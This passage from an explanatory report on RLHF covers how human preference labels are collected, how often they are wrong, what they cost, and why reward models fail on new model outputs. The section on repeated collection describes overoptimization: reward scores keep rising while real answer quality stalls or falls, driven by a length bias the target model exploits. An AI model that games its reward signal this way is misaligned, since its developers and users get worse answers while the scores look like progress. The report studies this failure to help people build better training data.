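# Human preference labels for RLHF: what they cost, how often they are wrong, and what reward-model disagreement reveals

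## How preference labels are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. They use the method for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. A program can check a sum or test code, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of what makes a story engaging can't be checked this way. The paper describes a public set of about 40,000 human comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia.

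To collect preference labels, developers ask people to compare answers rather than write good ones for the model to copy. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in a textbook on RLHF, gives the usual reason, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe that most later work follows. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers they had written, using about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to the model). The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Finally, the team trained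 the language model on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model to score each answer. People judged answers only in the second step, so any mistakes they made there carried over into the scores used in the third.

### One pair from start to finish

For example, the prompt might be "Which is heavier, a litre of water or a litre of cooking oil?" The language model being trained, called the target model, produces two answers. One reads, "Water. Oil is less dense, which is why it floats." The other reads, "Oil, because it is thicker." An annotator, a person paid to compare answers, marks the water answer as better. The prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer together form a preference pair.

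Collection methods vary. For *Llama 2*, Meta's report on a chat model, Touvron and colleagues (2023) had annotators write each prompt themselves and choose between two answers. The researchers drew the answers from two variants of the model at different settings of randomness to make them more varied. Ouyang's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking is a quick way to gather comparisons, since four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, but pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily in content. Developers generally want the answers to come from the target model or a close relative of it (on-policy data), which adds its own costs.

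The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single numerical score for a prompt and one answer. The reward margin of a pair is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.

To turn scores into something that labels can correct, developers use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength *p*, a positive number, and that a judge picks answer *i* over answer *j* with probability *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). Write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score, divide top and bottom by the chosen answer's strength, and only the difference between the scores is left:

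P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(reward margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−reward margin))

A margin of zero gives a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 2 means little until there is another score to hold it against. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

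loss = −ln(sigmoid(reward margin))

Suppose the reward model scores the water answer 1.5 and the oil answer 0.5. Minimizing the loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, each in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigned to the label. The table shows one update, with a step size of 1 for simplicity, first with the correct label and then with the label reversed.

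| | Water marked "chosen" | Oil marked "chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | +1 | −1 |
| Probability of this label | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Water score after the step | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| Oil score after the step | 0.23 | 1.23 |

The correct label widens the existing gap between the scores. The reversed label changes the scores almost three times as much, enough to put the oil answer ahead after one step. If the scores had started three points apart, the reversed label would have changed them about twenty times as much as the correct one. A mislabelled pair therefore changes a reward model most when the model had clearly scored the pair correctly. In practice, each step is tiny and training on other pairs moves the scores back. But the same network produces every score, so the reversed label also raises the scores of other answers that resemble "oil, because it is thicker".

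Developers then use the finished reward model to train the target model. The target model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only accurate on answers like those it was trained on. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the model a little after each batch of scored answers. In their earlier rounds, Touvron and colleagues relied on a simpler method. They sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model on it.

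*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same objective can be optimized without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the target model on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the starting model provides a baseline, and how far an answer's probability has moved from that baseline serves as its implicit score. DPO gives a pair more weight when these scores rank the rejected answer higher, so a reversed label on an easy pair has a strong effect on training here too.

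### What the annotator can answer

The simplest way to collect a preference label is to ask which of two responses is better. Most projects also ask how much better it is. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, compares a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint. The eight-point scale comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early assistant built at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn.

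Teams differ more in how they use the grades. Bai and colleagues threw out every comparison with the weakest grade and treated the rest as equal. Touvron and colleagues had four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and changed the loss to require a larger margin between the two responses' scores when the annotator saw a larger difference. The grades carried information, since the team's helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs from its own test set but in only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. Random guessing would get 50%.

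In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried a third treatment on an earlier Nvidia dataset, multiplying the loss by the grade so that a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, against 91.5 for both the plain loss and Meta's version. The gain is modest, and the weighting also makes a reversed "much better" label count three times as much as a reversed "slightly better" one.

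Wang and colleagues deliberately left out a tie option so that annotators would commit to a preference and look harder at small differences. Annotators could opt out only when neither answer was valid. An annotator who looks hard and still sees no difference therefore has to pick a side, and the data doesn't distinguish that pick from a real slight preference. Under the guidelines for the 2025 dataset, annotators in this position should lean slightly towards the shorter answer, so some of the "slightly better" labels in that dataset reflect only which answer was shorter.

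Written instructions for annotators range from almost nothing to many pages. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers use their own sense of what "helpful" means, hoping that variety and numbers would make up for the lack of control. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* rank the criteria: overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, with length and complexity of language mostly reserved for breaking ties. The vendor that manages the annotators may also affect the labels. In that dataset, the general, science and coding labels all come from one vendor and cluster at "better", while the multilingual labels come from another and cluster around no preference. The first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, but there isn't enough data to tell which.

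Overlap is the number of annotators who label the same pair independently. Nvidia sought three to five for both datasets. The 2024 team kept the three labels closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest labels were still more than two points apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. The average rounds to zero when two annotators slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, so a two-to-one majority was not always enough to keep a pair.

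### Error, ambiguity and difference of criteria

Wang and colleagues interpret wide disagreement among annotators as a sign that the task was too subjective or that people missed something important. These are very different problems for someone cleaning a dataset.

An annotator's error is a label that careful judges, applying the stated criteria, would reverse. For example, an annotator who believes that thick liquids are heavy might prefer an answer that says oil sinks in water. They would probably change their mind if they saw the oil floating in a bottle of salad dressing. In a real case, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but found that they often preferred answers with broken web links, which few of them had clicked.

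When a pair of answers is ambiguous, there is no settled correct label. A user might ask for a cat's name and get "Miso" and "Biscuit". Or a user might write "Tell me about Mercury" and get one answer about the planet and another about the metal, and sensible people would disagree about which the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors flag unclear prompts, and the contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that most of their prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to guess what someone else had meant.

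Two judges can both read carefully and still disagree because they use different criteria. Suppose a parent asks for an explanation of how vaccines work for a six-year-old. One answer talks about tiny soldiers and gets a detail wrong, while the other is accurate but uses the word "antigen". A judge who puts clarity first will choose the first answer, and one who puts accuracy first will choose the second. Unlike the disagreement over the cat's name, this one can be settled by an instruction that ranks the two criteria.

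Instructions can also change within a project. Ouyang's contractors were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. For the final evaluation, the team mostly reversed that order, with an exception for answers that were much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and not about anything high-stakes. The same contractor could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways in the two phases and follow the instructions correctly each time. An error rate can only be measured against a set of instructions, so where annotators follow their own intuitions, as they largely did at Anthropic, it is hard to say what would make most labels wrong.

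The chosen answer in a pair is the one judged better than the alternative, and it may still be incorrect. The 2025 Nvidia guidelines give the example of a user who asks who won Euro 2024. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the Spain answer, even though it has more mistakes, because the user asked about the winner. (The guidelines mistakenly label both answers "Response 1".) In Meta's safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs. Lambert notes that a reward model can still learn from pairs like these if the label ranks the two answers correctly. A mistake in a chosen answer therefore doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since the rejected answer may have been worse.

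Paying more people to re-read every pair would help show how many labels are wrong, but it would also raise the cost of each usable label. The reward model is an appealing alternative because it already exists and scoring a pair costs almost nothing. It has been trained on thousands of other labels, so a careless label can show up as a pair with a negative reward margin, meaning that the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

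The size of the margin also indicates how likely the annotator's choice was. Bai and colleagues checked how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scored answer at each score difference, and for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results closely followed the Bradley-Terry formula. By that formula, a margin of −3 means the annotator had about a 5% chance of choosing as they did. Such a label is worth rechecking, though it may be right. Checking margins won't catch a habit that most annotators share, such as trusting links they have not opened, because the reward model will learn it too.

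## What human preference labels cost: prices, contracts and budgets

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of human preference data at $1 or more for a single piece and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Lambert has worked with data vendors while at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Ai2, so these prices reflect a buyer's experience. But the book doesn't list the contracts behind them, and a price per prompt isn't the same as a price per label.

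Researchers who needed a price for a calculation have used figures near the bottom of this range. *Human or Synthetic* (2026), by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, uses $1.30 per pair. It divides the crowdworker bill from a 2022 data collection by Ganguli and colleagues, which was at least $60,000, by the number of samples, roughly 39,000 to 45,000 depending on the count. The result covers only the workers' pay, and because the bill was "at least" $60,000, it is closer to a minimum than an average. The paper applies this figure to several datasets with quite different histories, including one drawn from existing Reddit data. It presents the figure as what a similar collection would cost to repeat, not what anyone paid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates an even lower $0.67 per label, based on Google Cloud's list price of about 11 cents per 50 words for classifying text.

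### The Llama 2 estimate

The best-known price for a whole dataset is an outsider's estimate. *Llama 2* reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, but gives no price. When the model came out in July 2023, Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the comparisons would have cost about $25 million at market rates, though later in the same post he put the figure at $20 million. Within days, he cut the estimate to about $8 million.

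In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert explained that the first estimate had not distinguished prompts from turns. An annotator can start a conversation with one prompt and then compare two answers at every turn, and Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns. The corrections are not quite consistent. A note on the original post puts the error at a factor of two, while dividing $20 million by four turns gives $5 million, not $8 million. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* later gave a range of $6 million to $10 million, which Lambert and the hosts of a podcast had extrapolated from the price per comparison in known public contracts.

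Dividing $8 million by Meta's count gives about $5.60 per comparison, and the wider range gives $4.23 to $7.05. If annotators made a comparison at every turn, the same $8 million comes to about $22 per conversation. The unit price of the same contract therefore depends on whether the unit is a comparison or a conversation. Lambert ran into this problem again with a vendor's price list, and wrote in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* that it wasn't clear whether the prices were per conversation or per response.

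The $5.60 is also not independent evidence of what Meta paid. Lambert reached the $8 million total by applying a market rate to Meta's comparisons, so dividing it by the number of comparisons mostly gives back that rate. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats the $8 million with Lambert's post as its only source.

### What a contract involves

Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with the vendor delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks. At $5.60 each, that would buy about 89,000 comparisons, though not all of them will be usable. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions and checking the results, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. The later batches are bigger, and the hope is that the new data is visibly improving the model by week four or five.

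This account draws heavily on one purchase, which Interconnects identifies in *Futures of the data foundry business model* as Hugging Face's first attempt to buy human preference data for models it was training. The team wasn't ready to make full use of the labels and saw no meaningful gains on its evaluations. In the last weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

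Pausing the work would have been hard, because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in high demand, so buyers have to book them weeks in advance. New customers without a famous name or a large budget may have to wait. Lambert also describes vendors that delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and says that default contract terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

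Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so later labels can cost more than an early quote suggests. Lambert thinks buyers probably "waste" millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. A buyer who pays $5.60 per comparison and trains on half of them has paid $11.20 for each one used, and will have to buy more when the model changes.

### The price of a usable pair

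A simple formula covers most of these costs:

cost per usable pair = (hourly rate × time per judgement × overlap ÷ share of pairs kept) + overhead

Overlap multiplies the cost because the buyer pays every annotator who labels a pair. Dividing by the share of pairs kept spreads the cost of the discarded pairs over the rest. Overhead includes writing instructions, training annotators and running the software that shows them the answers.

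Suppose annotators cost $30 an hour and take five minutes per judgement, three of them label each pair, and the buyer keeps 60% of the pairs. Each judgement costs $2.50, so labelling a pair costs $7.50. Because only 60% of pairs are kept, each usable pair costs $12.50 before overhead. These figures are assumptions, but the number of annotators per pair and the share kept are close to those of Nvidia's 2024 dataset, which retained about 70% of its pairs.

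At $30 an hour, a $1 label would pay for one person to spend two minutes on a pair of responses, with no labels discarded. Differences in procedure could therefore explain the whole range from $1 to more than $10 per label, even if every annotator earned the same wage.

Doubling the hourly rate, the time or the overlap doubles the cost, since the formula multiplies them, but some can vary more than others. Using one annotator instead of three would cut the cost from $12.50 to $4.17, and keeping every pair would cut it to $7.50. Hiring an expert can raise it by far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, October 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, listed advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

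The table applies these rates to the example, still with three annotators per pair and 60% of pairs kept. The last column assumes a judgement takes 20 minutes, which seems reasonable if the annotator has to check a legal argument or run code.

| Hourly rate | One 5-minute judgement | Usable pair at 5 minutes | Usable pair at 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, assumed general annotator | $2.50 | $12.50 | $50 |
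| $120, software engineer | $10.00 | $50.00 | $200 |
| $170, physicist | $14.17 | $70.83 | $283 |
| $400, attorney | $33.33 | $166.67 | $667 |

The hourly rate affects the price most, with time per judgement a fairly close second. Moving from the general annotator to the attorney multiplies the price by 13, and the longer judgement multiplies it by another four. A higher hourly rate also makes the other choices more expensive. Using one annotator instead of three saves about $8 per usable pair at $30 an hour and about $111 at $400. Buyers of legal data therefore have a much stronger financial reason to settle for a single opinion, regardless of the effect on the error rate.

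The table probably overstates what most expert labels cost. Two of the three advertised rates are maximums, and the advertised work is to "help train next-generation AI systems", which can include many tasks besides comparing two answers. But the rates are what the expert receives, and the buyer also pays the vendor's share. The vendor Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, an annotator who earns $30 an hour costs the buyer $45 an hour, the $12.50 pair would cost $18.75, and the attorneys' $167 pair would cost $250.

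### What vendors' revenue includes

Mercor recruits professionals to train and test AI models. Its revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to 茄子, which cites The Information's account of a financial document. About 91% of revenue came from companies that build AI models. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

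Not all of that revenue is spending on preference pairs, because vendors also sell rubrics (checklists for grading an answer), test tasks and training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software where a model can practise. Mercor's announcement of a $750 million funding round, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), describes a business built around evaluations, further training of models and practice environments. Earlier in the year, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

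Snorkel AI also combines human work with software. Its experts design tasks and rubrics, and software does much of the quality checking. In September 2026, Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion* reported that its annualized revenue had passed $350 million, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier. Snorkel charges for the finished data rather than for hours of work, so even a customer who knew the total bill couldn't easily work out the cost of a single human judgement.

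The subtitle of *Alignment-as-a-service* attributes more than $750 million a year of Scale AI's revenue to RLHF data, but the Forbes report that Interconnects quotes gives that figure as the whole company's annualized revenue in late 2023. Scale AI's revenue was already about $250 million in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the company had long labelled data for self-driving cars and the military. RLHF may well have driven most of the growth, but the published total doesn't separate RLHF revenue from the rest.

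### Human data against compute

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of large data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the reported cost of the computing power used to train six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

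The comparison is uneven because it sets everything the vendors sold, to any customer and for any purpose, against the final training runs of just six models. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that they left out research before those runs and the cost of building data centres. Even if their result is correct, a developer could learn little from it about how its own budget divides between people and chips.

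Zhu and Kang also give two examples of individual models, both of which assume a price of $100 per data point. The developers of MiniMax-M1 spent about $500,000 on computing power and used about 140,000 training samples. At $100 each, human labels for those samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that even if this estimate were ten times too high, the data would still cost about three times as much as the compute. But the two costs would be equal at $3.57 per sample, which is well within the range of prices for preference labels. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues used, the data would have cost $182,000, less than half the compute bill. Neither price fits well, because these samples were training tasks rather than preference pairs, and it isn't clear how many of them a person labelled.

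The other example is more convincing, though the project is tiny. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost $360 in compute to train and used 600 annotations. Human labels would cost more than the compute at any price above 60 cents each. For a small team that adapts an existing model, human labels could easily be the main expense.

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 went to compute and infrastructure. That leaves $5.32 billion for everything else, including salaries and marketing. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that on human data, it would still have spent more on compute.

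Some of that compute served customers, which Zhu and Kang would reasonably exclude. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. In the same six months, Mercor's sales to all AI model companies came to about $560 million. Anthropic spent more than ten times that on compute that didn't serve customers. Other vendors sell human data too, but for Anthropic's spending on human data to match its spending on that compute, they would together have had to sell Anthropic nearly ten times as much as Mercor sold to the whole industry.

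Zhu and Kang's claim may hold for the final training runs they counted and probably does for some small projects. It does not hold for total spending at Anthropic, and none of their figures isolate preference labels. The closest to a preference-only comparison is in Lambert's *Llama 2 follow-up* on Interconnects, where he guesses that the whole project cost $20 million to $45 million. The $8 million for preference data would then be 18% to 40% of the total, a large share, but both figures are an outsider's estimates.

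### Why a price says little about quality

Most contracts for preference labels are secret. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its complete human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The public evidence on prices consists of a few crowdwork bills, list prices, job advertisements and the recollections of one experienced buyer. It includes almost no large contracts for expert labels, where the price per pair is probably highest.

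The price of labels doesn't show which ones are right. In *Llama 2*, Meta's team reports that annotation from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, although this was for example answers written by people rather than comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human preference dataset did much worse than another as training data, and the gap remained after they removed duplicates and restricted the topics. They had assigned both datasets the same price of $1.30 per pair, so their budgets treated them as equally good value.

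A high price doesn't guarantee human judgement either. Interconnects warns that buyers find it increasingly hard to be sure a language model didn't produce some or all of a vendor's data. An annotator can save time by having a chatbot compare the two answers, and still bill for reading them carefully.

Some of the easiest ways to lower the price are also likely to let more errors through. In the $30-an-hour example, a buyer who pays for one judgement per pair and discards nothing gets each pair for $2.50 instead of $12.50. If the annotator takes one minute instead of five, the price falls to 50 cents. The same money then buys 25 times as many pairs, each judged only once.

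## Why labels have to be bought again for each new model

Training on preference labels changes how the target model writes, and the old pairs then become a poorer guide to its answers.

Suppose the target model at first writes recipes that are short and often missing a step. Annotators keep choosing the longer recipe because it is more likely to be complete. A reward model can fit these labels well by scoring longer recipes higher. Training then lengthens the target model's recipes until they are all complete and some include irrelevant background. Length is now a bad guide to quality. But annotators never rejected a recipe for being too long in the old pairs, so the reward model still gives the longest ones the highest scores.

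Researchers call this overoptimization. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels on the starting model's answers won't fix it. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best fit for the kind of answers in the labeled pairs. The best fit for the starting model's answers is generally not the best fit for the trained model's answers, even with unlimited labels.

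DPO has no separate reward model, but it has a related problem. If the target model would almost never write either answer in a pair, training mostly adjusts the probabilities of text that users will almost never see. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images, counts an answer as on-policy if the starting model gives it more than some tiny probability. It argues that DPO can't teach a model an answer it would never have written. Strictly, this holds only for answers with zero probability, and Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models give every possible answer some probability. The paper also argues that the training signal vanishes for very unlikely answers. That can't be true at the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical and every pair has the same weight. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much DPO learns from another model's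 answers.

### Repeated rounds of collection

The best-documented case of repeated collection is *Llama 2*. Meta's annotators delivered comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the team trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before each new round of training, the team collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first seven held about a fifth of the total, and the last three held 45%.

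The later pairs were also harder to judge. As the model improved, annotators marked a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better". Meta's reward model did little better than chance on the closest pairs, so a developer whose model keeps improving buys more and more labels that each provide less information.

Two public reward models agreed with the annotators on only 53% and 54% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, while Meta's own model agreed on 63%. Part of the gap may come from Meta's annotation guidelines, which the public models had never been trained on. The test pairs were also hard for Meta's own model, which scored 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Meta kept public datasets in its training mix and saw no harm from them.

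Meta didn't report what would have happened if it had stopped collecting labels after the first few batches. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar routine at Anthropic, which updated its models roughly weekly with fresh labels. Both companies evidently thought the new labels were worth buying, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented".

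In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a simulation to measure the effect of fresh preference pairs. A large reward model replaced the human annotators and labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a new, smaller reward model and used it to train a small target model, which they reset to its starting point every time. They measured how far the target model had drifted using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

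With the first round's reward model, the target model's true score collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200. A reward model trained only on the fourth round's pairs avoided the collapse with no more pairs than the first, which is good evidence that the freshness of the labels itself matters. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The old pairs were still useful. Combining all four rounds gave the best results, though it also gave the reward model four times as much data. A sample from all the rounds, no larger than a single round, did slightly better than the newest pairs alone. This may be because the target model restarted each time, so it began by writing the kind of answers that the old pairs covered. The old pairs might be less useful to a developer who continues training from the latest version. The annotator was also simulated, so the labels had no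 errors from fatigue or carelessness.

Ackermann and colleagues found a way to get more out of old pairs without buying new labels. They multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = (new probability of chosen answer ÷ old probability) × (new probability of rejected answer ÷ old probability)

A pair counts four times as much if the trained model is twice as likely as the starting model to write each of the two answers, and a quarter as much if it is half as likely to write each. The researchers retrain the reward model with updated weights at intervals during training. In their tests on summarization and chat, this method beat both standard PPO and DPO. But it can only reweight existing pairs, so it has no relevant label to use if none of the old recipes mentions the history of the saucepan.

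### A reward model trained on other models' answers

Kutalev and Markoff's team at SaluteDevices continually updates its language models. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), they report that it was very expensive to maintain a large set of labelled answers from the current version. They first trained a reward model on answers from other models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral. Annotators then labelled pairs of answers from the team's own target model, and the reward model agreed with them on 56% of the pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

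Kutalev and Markoff suspected that the reward model had mostly learned to prefer long answers. In their data, the better answer was also the longer one in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the type of task. They trained a reward model on data in which the longer answer was better as often as the shorter one, and tested it on ten types of task. The table gives simple averages across the ten types.

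| Who wrote the test answers | Accuracy when the longer answer was better | Accuracy when the shorter answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | 80% | 67% |
| The target model | 66% | 46% |

The reward model did worse than chance on the target model's answers in seven of the ten task types when the shorter answer was better. For summaries, it was right 72% of the time when the longer summary was better and 34% of the time when the shorter one was.

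Accuracy was likely to drop somewhat anyway, because two answers from the same model tend to resemble each other more than an answer from GPT-4 resembles one from Mistral. But harder pairs should push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. An accuracy of 34% means the reward model was usually picking the longer summary even when annotators preferred the shorter one. Balancing the training data did not prevent this. Kutalev and Markoff don't report the number of test pairs for each task type, so the accuracy figures for individual tasks may be noisy.

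During PPO training of the target model, the reward model's scores rose steadily, and at first the answers got longer. In side-by-side comparisons with the starting model, the trained model was better at some types of task and worse at others.

### Three DPO runs and a perplexity filter

Kutalev and Markoff then trained their 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on three datasets. The first was their existing set of about 200,000 off-policy pairs, meaning other models had written the answers. For the second, they used a measure called perplexity to search a larger collection for pairs that their own model might plausibly have written.

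Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a given language model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. For an answer of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of ln(probability of each token))

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens in an answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at every step. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

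To build the filter, the researchers had their model answer a set of prompts for each of the ten task types and calculated the perplexity of every answer. For each type, they set the cut-off at the perplexity that 95% of the model's answers fell below. They didn't use the maximum because a few outliers could have set the limit. They then merged their dataset with Nectar, a large public dataset, and kept only the pairs in which both answers had a perplexity below the cut-off for their task type. Finally, they balanced the task types so that none had more than twice as many pairs as another, which left about 380,000 pairs.

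The filter is only a rough test of whether the model would have written an answer. Because it has no lower limit, a dull, predictable answer passes easily even if the model would have written something more interesting. The filter also doesn't check whether the label is right.

The third dataset was strictly on-policy. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the two that differed most. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed, about 11,000 in total.

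| | Off-policy | Filtered by perplexity | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 200,000 | about 380,000 | about 11,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Wins against the starting model | 57 to 43 | 64 to 36 | 64 to 36 |
| Task types that got worse | some | 2 of 10, slightly | none |

The on-policy run matched the filtered one with about 3% as many pairs and made no task type worse. But the on-policy pairs also had much cleaner labels. Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agreed removes many careless mistakes and many ambiguous pairs, and choosing very different answers makes the pairs easier to judge. Any of these could explain why so few pairs were enough. A fairer test would have kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed and used one annotator's label for each pair. Kutalev and Markoff already had the labels to do this.

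The filter's contribution is just as hard to determine. The second run added Nectar, whose labels came from a language model, and used a different learning rate and an extra pass through the data. Without a run on the merged dataset before filtering, the improvement from 57 wins to 64 could be due to Nectar.

The filter did save on annotation. The 11,000 on-policy pairs took at least 33,000 human judgements, not counting the pairs the researchers threw away. At the $2.50 per judgement assumed earlier, that comes to at least $82,500. The next version of the model would need a new set of labelled pairs, whereas filtering the existing pairs again would take only computing time.

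Kutalev and Markoff also used the filter to stop their models from repeating themselves. They took about 40,000 pairs in which the rejected answer contained repeated text, which a program can detect without an annotator. Although the answers came from the company's own models, only about 7,000 pairs passed the filter for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on those pairs cut the share of answers with repetitions from 11.7% to 3.55% on prompts that tended to cause them. The low pass rate suggests that answers from the same family of models may not always be close enough to count as on-policy.

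### What has to match

A reward model can also be mismatched with the target model for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same target model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The target model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reasonably accurate reward models, all built on Tulu models and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO, raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7.

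Three other reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a relative of the target model. They were more accurate than any of the nine on the paper's own benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. But they raised the target model's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Two reward models built on Tulu but trained on different prompts fell in between, at 57.0 and 58.5.

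*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites this paper as evidence for collecting on-policy data, but the result doesn't fully support that claim. In the main comparison, "off-policy" describes the model that the reward model was built on, not the model that wrote the answers. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained on the same preference pairs as most of the successful ones. This is fairly good news for developers with old labels, because rebuilding a reward model on a new base takes computing power but no new judgements.

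When Malik and colleagues used the reward models only to choose the best of 16 answers from the unchanged target model, the Llama-based ones did better than all the others. This fits the idea that the trouble comes from drift, because choosing among answers doesn't change how the model writes them.

### When other models' answers are good enough

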